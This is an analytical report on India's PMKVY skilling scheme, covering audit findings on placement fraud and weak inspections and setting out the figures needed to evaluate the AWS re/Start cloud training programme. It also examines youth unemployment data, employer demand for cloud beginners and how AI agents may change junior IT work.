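Part of the rise in the second phase may reflect better reporting. Training companies received the last 20% of their fee only when they could show that trainees had jobs, which gave them a reason both to find jobs for trainees and to send in the paperwork. In the third phase, the share of the fee that depended on jobs rose to 30%, yet the job rate collapsed. The ministry attributes low placement to the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. If that was the cause, paying for results apparently could not make up for a bad job market.

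The rate for information technology was 42%, close to the average, but it is of little use for judging a cloud course because nearly two thirds of PMKVY's IT certificates were for data entry operators.

The evidence for a recorded job could be weak. Self-employed trainees had to provide a signed statement, and the rules did not list which occupations qualified. Self-employed tailors made up a tenth of all recorded placements. Many of them may well have been earning money from sewing, but the records don't show how much they earned or for how long. Cultus would have the same difficulty verifying the earnings of a graduate who reports working as a freelance cloud consultant.

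In Kerala, two training companies claimed 49 jobs with three employers and submitted appointment letters and payslips as proof. Auditors visited the employers, who confirmed five of the jobs and said they had not issued the other documents. The state recovered 22.33 lakh rupees (about 2.2 million) and blacklisted both companies. CAG does not estimate how common such fraud was across India, so this case does not show that 90% of PMKVY's placements were false. Asking the employers was a simple check, and it exposed the false claims. Project AMBER also tied part of its payments to jobs, so any contract of that kind with Cultus would need the same check.

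### NSDC's own part

NSDC managed the central part of PMKVY, which produced 92% of the certificates in the second and third phases. Its weakest results came from a branch that let "best-in-class" employers certify their own staff without any training. This branch certified about 1.26 million people. One film company, Neelima Moving Pictures, certified 33,493 supposed employees in jobs such as actor, dancer and editor, although its LinkedIn page listed a size of two to ten people. The ministry responded that such firms were small but had many people connected with them, and that it had paid each candidate only once.

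NSDC's inspectors were supposed to catch such problems. Auditors read 1,463 of their reports and found that 84% had no location data. One inspector recorded 30 visits in three states on 23 February 2020, and 45 reports reused photographs from other classes. The ministry said that staff had shared one login and uploaded material from head office when connections failed. It has since introduced individual logins and an app that accepts only live photographs, and closed this branch of the scheme.

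NSDC also kept 12.16 crore rupees of interest that it should have returned, and repaid it after auditors raised the matter. CAG says NSDC overcharged the ministry 24.13 crore for administration, but the ministry says the rules allowed the expense. These sums are small beside the 8,813 crore that NSDC received. The inspection reports are more worrying for the AWS programme, because NSDC chose Cultus and the partners have not named an independent checker.

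### What has changed, and the latest figures

PMKVY's fourth phase began in February 2023. The ministry says it now confirms trainees' identities through Aadhaar, gives trainers and assessors individual IDs, includes on-the-job training and follows people for a year after they are certified. CAG checked data on the first 945,000 people certified, up to October 2024, but did not examine how the new phase works in practice. More than half had no email address or shared one with someone else. Only 175 phone numbers were invalid and 2,263 were repeated, so a telephone survey should now be possible.

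The ministry also stopped tracking placements. According to IANS's *Nearly 1.11 crore candidates certified under PMKVY 1.0-3.0* (2026), Jayant Chaudhary told Parliament in July 2026 that the fourth phase does not monitor placements because it lets trainees choose varied careers. He said there were 2.44 million placements in the first three phases, about 120,000 more than in the audit. The additional placements may have been reported late.

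The widely quoted 7% placement rate is hard to interpret. Business Standard's *Only 7% of candidates placed after PMKVY training, shows data* (2026) reports that the scheme's public dashboard showed 200,224 placements among 2.85 million people trained by 28 August 2026. The article treats these totals as covering several phases, but the first three phases alone trained 13.7 million people. *Empowering India's Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a review from the government's Press Information Bureau, gives 2.82 million trained in the fourth phase by the end of June. The dashboard therefore appears to cover only the fourth phase, in which nobody has to report a placement. If so, 7% is probably well below the share who found work, but the true rate could be 20% or 50%.

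Tracking people for a year could give the ministry more information than a placement count, because it would show who was still working. Business Standard reports that the tracking covers employment and further study, but the July and August figures include no employment rate from it. The rural scheme DDU-GKY still produces a placement figure, which a parliamentary panel has used to press the government, according to Hindustan Times' *A third of skilling scheme trainees remain unplaced* (2026).

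The fourth phase has good figures for the earlier stages. The table compares its courses for AI jobs with all its courses, assuming the dashboard covers only this phase.

| Stage | All courses, 28 August 2026 | Share of enrolled | AI courses, 30 June 2026 | Share of enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 3.54 million | 100% | 53,449 | 100% |
| Trained | 2.85 million | 81% | 39,104 | 73% |
| Assessed | 2.04 million | 58% | 28,345 | 53% |
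| Certified | 1.95 million | 55% | 25,466 | 48% |

On the AI courses, 90% of those assessed got a certificate. Most of those who enrolled but had no certificate had left the course or had not yet been assessed. A training company could therefore truthfully advertise a 90% pass rate for a course on which fewer than half of those enrolled had a certificate.

In July 2022 the ministry told NSDC that the main reason for poor placement was choosing occupations without studying skill gaps or demand. Business Standard reported that four years later, Chaudhary told Parliament the government had not specifically assessed demand for AI skills. The ministry may still have good grounds for expecting AI and cloud jobs.

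### Other technology companies' targets

Several technology companies have announced similar plans in India. For most of these plans, the targets are easy to find but the results are not. In the table, "none found" means that no public figure turned up, though the companies may hold unpublished figures.

| Programme | Target | Deadline | What counts as trained | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
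| AWS and the ministry, for industrial training institutes | none found | none found | unclear | none found |
| Oracle | 500,000 people | 2028 | unclear | none found |
| Salesforce | 100,000 people | end of 2026 | unclear | none found |
| IBM and Uttar Pradesh | 150,000 people | none found | unclear | none found |
| SOAR, the ministry's AI lessons | none found | none found | a certificate for a course | over 517,000 enrolled and 100,000 certified by August 2026 |

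The missing AWS result is the most unfortunate because the earlier programme involved the same company and ministry. Industrial training institutes teach trades over a longer period than PMKVY, so their students would not be a perfect comparison with re/Start trainees, but knowing how many finished the AWS lessons would have helped set a realistic target for the foundational track. Salesforce has the earliest deadline, so readers will soon be able to see whether it publishes more than a total.

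SOAR is better documented than the rest because officials have released certificate counts as well as enrolments, although in July 2026 PIB gave only the enrolments, even though officials had released a certificate count in the spring. PIB describes SOAR as a programme for teachers and for school pupils from class 6 upwards. Most of those pupils are years away from looking for work, so it would be unfair to judge SOAR by whether participants find jobs. Schools may also push their pupils to finish, which makes SOAR a less exact guide to completion among adults on the foundational track.

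Short, free courses attract enrolments easily. YUVA AI for ALL, a four-and-a-half-hour government introduction to AI, had 8.5 million enrolments by July 2026, according to PIB. The AWS lessons would reach far fewer people, at 150,000, and would be more valuable only if those people learned more.

Adding these targets together would also overstate how many people get training. A student in Lucknow could take an Oracle course, an IBM course and the AWS lessons, and be counted three times. Oracle's plan with Uttar Pradesh may overlap with its target of 500,000.

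### The figures that would allow a check

To assess re/Start, an outsider would need five numbers for each group of trainees: how many started, how many finished, how many passed the AWS exam, and how many had a verified job three months and twelve months after the course ended. All five should cover the same people. Otherwise, reports on a fast-growing programme will compare one year's jobs with another year's students.

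The first three figures are easy to collect. Cultus could count anyone who attended in the first week as a starter, and anyone who attended, say, 80% of classes and completed the required labs as a finisher. Online classes and labs leave login records, which are harder to lose than a paper register, though they don't prove who was at the keyboard. AWS already knows who passed its exam and could publish that number itself.

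The programme should define what counts as a job before the first results come in, including a minimum number of hours and a minimum wage. It should count internships and self-employment separately and record whether each job involves cloud computing. People who already had the same job when they enrolled should not count as placements. The three-month figure shows whether the course leads quickly to work. The twelve-month figure matters because many people soon leave their jobs, as happened in Project AMBER.

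NSDC could verify job placements partly from records the government already has. A jobs scheme launched in 2025 pays up to 15,000 rupees to first-time employees registered with the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which manages retirement savings for workers at formal firms. With trainees' consent, NSDC could ask the fund how many re/Start graduates had an employer paying in for them. This would miss freelancers and people at very small firms, so someone independent of Cultus should also phone employers, as the auditors in effect did in Kerala. Checking 400 randomly chosen claims would be enough to estimate the share of false ones to within about five percentage points.

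Suppose 10,000 people start, 8,500 finish, 5,000 pass the exam, 3,400 have a verified job after three months and 2,700 have one after a year. Cultus could report the three-month result as 40% of finishers or 34% of starters, and the one-year result as 27% of starters. All three percentages would be accurate, and anyone with the five counts could calculate them.

The foundational track needs fewer figures: how many different people registered, how many finished, and how many went on to re/Start. Because the programme is mainly for smaller cities, both tracks should also report where learners live, and re/Start should report where its graduates work.

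Even if the first re/Start group began on launch day, its three-month job figure could not be available before February 2027, or its twelve-month figure before November 2027.

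## Whether employers are hiring beginners for cloud and AI work

Official surveys from 2026 strongly indicate that many young people in Indian cities need jobs. These surveys count people rather than vacancies, so they are much less useful for estimating how many jobs are open to someone who has just finished a cloud course. Evidence of a shortage of cloud workers usually comes from surveys of employers, and AWS paid for a prominent one.

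### Young people in the official surveys

India's statistics ministry, MoSPI, surveys about 89,000 households a month. The table shows what people were doing in an average week, according to its *Monthly Bulletin, PLFS July, 2026* (2026). The first three columns are percentages of everyone in the group. The unemployment rate is the percentage without work among those who were working or available for work.

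| Group, July 2026 | Had work | Unemployed | Neither | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban men, 15–29 | 50.2 | 9.5 | 40.3 | 15.9 |
| Urban women, 15–29 | 15.2 | 5.7 | 79.1 | 27.2 |
| All urban, 15–29 | 33.5 | 7.7 | 58.8 | 18.6 |
| All rural, 15–29 | 35.4 | 5.8 | 58.8 | 14.1 |
| All urban, 15 and over | 47.0 | 3.4 | 49.6 | 6.7 |

"Neither" includes students and people who look after a home. Young women in cities do worst by a wide margin. Few of them are in the job market, and more than a quarter of those who are have no work. Those who can study only from home will also need a job they can do from home.

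The survey counts anyone who worked for at least one hour in the week as employed. That includes a graduate who works only on Saturday mornings in an uncle's shop, although re/Start would probably accept that person as underemployed. The number of young people who could use a better job must therefore be well above the number counted as unemployed.

A more encouraging official figure puts youth unemployment at 9.9% in 2025, down from 10.9% in 2022, according to Open Magazine's *Youth Unemployment Falls to 9.9%* (2026). The government credits its jobs, manufacturing and training schemes for the fall. This figure probably comes from a different measure, based on what people did over a whole year. Someone who worked for most of the year but was between jobs last week counts as employed on the yearly measure and unemployed on the weekly one. There is also a gap for everyone aged 15 and over.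 Namma KPSC's *Periodic Labour Force Survey 2025*, an exam-coaching site's summary of the annual results, gives 3.1% unemployment for this group, against 5.1% in the weekly figures for July 2026. The weekly measure is more useful to a trainee three months after a course.

National unemployment has fallen slightly since the launch, to 4.9% in October, according to EconoTimes' *India's October Jobless Rate Falls to 4.9%, Below Poll Forecast* (2026). But the improvement was in rural areas. The urban rate rose slightly between July and September, to 6.8%, according to EconoTimes' *India's Unemployment Rate Falls to 5.1% as Rural Joblessness Eases* (2026). A change of a tenth or two of a percentage point is within the survey's margin of error, so it does not show that city jobs were disappearing. But there is no sign of a boom in urban hiring that would make it easy to place 10,000 beginners.

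These surveys also could not show whether the programme worked, because the published national unemployment rate would look the same whether every re/Start graduate found work or none did. India's labour force is about 654 million people, so the rate's ordinary sampling error of about a tenth of a percentage point corresponds to roughly 700,000 people, seventy times the number of re/Start places.

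### The 87 million

Most of the 87 million people aged 15 to 29 who are not studying, working or in training are probably not waiting for a course like this one.

The number appears in *Reimagining Skilling for Viksit Bharat@2047* (2026), by the think tank NITI Aayog, and comes from a survey in 2021, during the pandemic. According to a note under the report's population chart, about 88% of the group were doing domestic duties. That is about 77 million people, presumably most of them women, which leaves about 10 million others. Someone who cooks for a family and looks after small children cannot easily attend a nine-to-five course for 12 weeks. NITI Aayog lists caregiving, safety and restrictions on travel among the barriers women face.

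Sources disagree on whether the 87 million includes people looking for work. Business Standard's *87 mn Indian youth are not studying, working or in training* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, gives a definition that includes the unemployed. The chart's note excludes people seeking jobs, and the chart places the 87 million outside the labour force and shows 20 million unemployed people in a separate box. The note is more likely to be right about this number. If so, the headline figure leaves out the people most likely to apply for re/Start.

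A newer estimate suggests the wider problem persists. About 25% of people aged 15 to 29 were not in work, education or training in 2025, according to Namma KPSC. That share may include job-seekers, so comparing it with the earlier figure of 87 million cannot show a trend.

### Graduates without graduate jobs

The earlier Indian re/Start courses mostly took people with degrees, and job prospects for graduates are poor. NITI Aayog puts graduate unemployment at 13% and says only 8.25% of graduates work in jobs that match their qualifications, according to NDTV's *Despite Training 7.67 Crore Individuals, Outcomes Remain Uneven*. In September 2026, the share of graduates who were working or looking for work reached a five-year low, according to Business Standard's *Job-seeking, working grads' share in labour market at 5-yr low in Sep* (2026), which used data from the Centre for Monitoring Indian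 Economy, a private research company. The number of educated people had grown faster than employment, and fewer graduates were actively looking for work. Graduates who stop looking are not counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can make a bad market look slightly better.

These figures could reflect a lack of skills among graduates, a lack of jobs for them, or both. NITI Aayog emphasises the lack of skills more, saying that teaching is too theoretical and gives students little work to show employers.

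The government's preferred statistic supports this view less than it seems to. PIB's *Skill India Mission Anniversary & World Youth Skills Day* (2026) cites the India Skills Report, an annual study in which the share of people judged employable rose from 46% in 2020 to 56.4% in 2026. If a lack of skills were the main reason graduates were out of work, a ten-point rise should have drawn more of them into the job market, not fewer. This is only suggestive, because the two studies measure different things and some graduates stay out of the job market for other reasons, such as preparing for government exams.

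The regular paid jobs that beginners in cloud support generally need are also scarce in India. According to NITI Aayog, 58% of the labour force is self-employed and only 22% has regular paid work.

### What employers told Gallup

One example of the case that employers are desperate for cloud skills is a study that AWS commissioned from the polling company Gallup, which surveyed 769 Indian employers (AWS, 2023). Of these, 93% were trying to fill jobs that needed digital skills, and 88% said it was hard to find people. The study is now almost four years old, and AWS had an interest in the result. Gallup may have done the survey well, but the answers support less than AWS concluded from them.

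The study counted basic skills such as email and word processing as "digital skills", so the 88% could include employers who could not find an accountant comfortable with spreadsheets as well as those who could not find a cloud architect. Employers who have difficulty hiring may also be unwilling to hire beginners. Firms often complain of a shortage when they want someone with five years' experience but offer a salary such people will not accept.

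Several details in the same announcement suggest that employers were not short of beginners. AWS had already trained more than four million people in India since 2017, at levels from basic to advanced. If employers were still struggling after that, giving another 150,000 people basic lessons seems unlikely to change much. AWS was also starting a version of re/Start for unemployed and underemployed IT professionals who wanted mid-level cloud jobs. People with IT experience were therefore looking for work despite the supposed shortage, and some of them would presumably have taken a junior job. Kirti Seth, who headed the skills council of the IT industry body NASSCOM, said that India had the smallest gap between demand and supply of technology workers among the leading countries for such work.

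Placements from the Magic Bus course are a useful check on the survey, because its trainees were looking for work in the following year. Only 36% had been placed by January 2024, which Magic Bus blamed on slow hiring by IT companies. Hiring may have collapsed within months of the survey, but it seems at least as likely that firms were short of skilled people and still had little interest in beginners.

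60% of the employers preferred a bachelor's degree even for entry-level IT staff, though 91% said they would accept certificates or training courses instead. A firm may accept a certificate in principle and still pick the graduate when both apply. In 2026 NITI Aayog was still naming degree-based hiring as an obstacle, so the change of attitude that AWS hoped for had evidently not gone far. For a re/Start trainee who left education after school, employers' preference for degrees could matter more than anything in the syllabus.

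### Growth in the cloud business

The industry's growth is a better argument for future demand. Amazon alone plans to spend billions of dollars on Indian data centres, and AWS expected its Hyderabad site to support an average of more than 48,000 full-time jobs a year. But forecasts of this kind commonly count builders, electricians and suppliers as well as the company's own staff. A re/Start graduate might get one of the jobs installing equipment, but most cloud support work is for the customers who rent the machines, and they can be anywhere. The Hyderabad data centre could serve a firm in Indore without creating a job for the graduate in either city.

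AWS also reported that 21% of organisations running most of their business on the cloud had at least doubled their yearly revenue, compared with 9% of those that used it less or not at all. Fast-growing young firms tend to start on the cloud because they own no servers, so the difference does not show that moving to the cloud makes a firm grow, let alone hire.

The supply of applicants is growing too. Eight days before the launch, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced AI training for 10 million young people over the next year, according to a Business Standard headline. Most will never apply for a cloud job, but if one in a hundred did, that would be 100,000 applicants, or ten for every re/Start place. The ministry has not assessed the demand for AI skills, so nobody planning these courses can say whether employers have enough jobs for the trainees.

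### What AI does to a junior technician's work

AI agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. They can now test the tailor's backup script as well as write it, read the server's error log, and work out which firewall rule is blocking visitors. They can therefore do much of the scripting and first-line support that Magic Bus trained people for, but they can't fit a new machine into a rack.

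Suppose a support company employs ten beginners to answer 2,000 requests a month, and an AI agent starts to settle half of them. The company then needs only five beginners, unless lower prices double the number of requests. It may need even fewer, because the remaining requests will be the difficult ones, which it might prefer to give to someone with a few years' experience.

Lower prices could bring in a lot of business, though. A tailor in Indore who would never have hired an IT technician might pay a small monthly fee to one who uses an AI agent to look after forty shops. Somebody still has to hold the passwords, decide whether the agent may delete anything, and answer the phone when orders stop coming through. Firms that stop hiring beginners will also run short of experienced staff later, although each can hope its competitors will do the training.

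AI could therefore increase or reduce junior hiring, and a fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. High interest rates make companies cautious, and companies that recruited too many people in a boom will recruit fewer afterwards. Both would reduce the number of jobs for beginners, because it is easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people.

Comparing different kinds of junior work would help identify the cause. If it were interest rates, jobs for beginners should shrink in equipment installation as well as scripting. If it were AI, scripting and first-line support jobs should shrink, and installation jobs should shrink much less. If it were over-hiring, the losses should be mainly in the firms that had expanded fastest. A researcher would need payroll records by age, occupation and employer to distinguish these explanations, and MoSPI's monthly bulletin has none of that detail.

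Retraining a call centre worker for cloud support may only move that person from one job that AI is changing to another. This strengthens the case for adding AI-assisted work to the course.

### Counting vacancies properly

Counts of job advertisements can overstate the demand for beginners. One employer may post the same vacancy on three sites, or leave it up for months after filling it. "Entry-level" advertisements quite often ask for two years' experience. A search that returns 15,000 cloud jobs in India might include a few hundred that a re/Start graduate could get.

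IT companies' headcounts are reliable as totals, but a company can grow by 5,000 people while hiring fewer graduates if it takes on experienced staff instead. The number of graduates who start work is more informative, although it counts programmers and support technicians together. Campus offers are less reliable because a company can postpone the starting date.

The most direct evidence would be written statements from employers that they intend to hire, which Project AMBER required before each class. Cultus could ask each employer how many people without experience it expects to hire in the next six months, for which tasks, in which city and at what pay. Ten-minute phone calls to fifty employers in and around Coimbatore would give better evidence of the prospects of a class there than a national survey.

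### Staying, moving or working remotely

MoSPI's monthly results divide the country only into rural and urban areas, so they group Indore with Mumbai and cannot show whether smaller cities have cloud jobs. The experience of earlier courses is not encouraging. Don Bosco recruited in smaller cities for jobs in big ones, and AMBER's technology jobs were also concentrated in a few places.

Whether moving is worthwhile depends on the pay. Average monthly wages in the earlier courses give a rough idea of the choice a graduate would face. They were 19,150 rupees at Magic Bus and, at AMBER, about 30,400 for technology trainees and about 12,000 for sales and call centre workers.

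Suppose a graduate who lives with their parents could earn 12,000 rupees a month locally, and a shared room, food and travel in Bengaluru would cost 12,000 more than living at home. They would need a salary of 24,000 in Bengaluru to break even. A salary of 30,400 would leave 18,400 after the extra costs, but 19,150 would leave only about 7,000, less than the local job would pay. A first cloud job may still be worth a temporary loss if it leads to a better one, but a family living on 10,000 rupees a month may not be able to lend the difference.

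Remote work would let a graduate stay in Indore and save the rent of living elsewhere, but an employer willing to hire a beginner there remotely can also hire one in Delhi, Kochi or anywhere else with a good connection, so the graduate would compete with the whole country for the job. New technicians also learn a lot by sitting next to someone who has seen the fault before, so an employer may well want beginners in the office even if it lets experienced staff work from home. A graduate who wants to stay might have better prospects with a local firm that needs someone on site, such as a hospital or a factory with its own computers.
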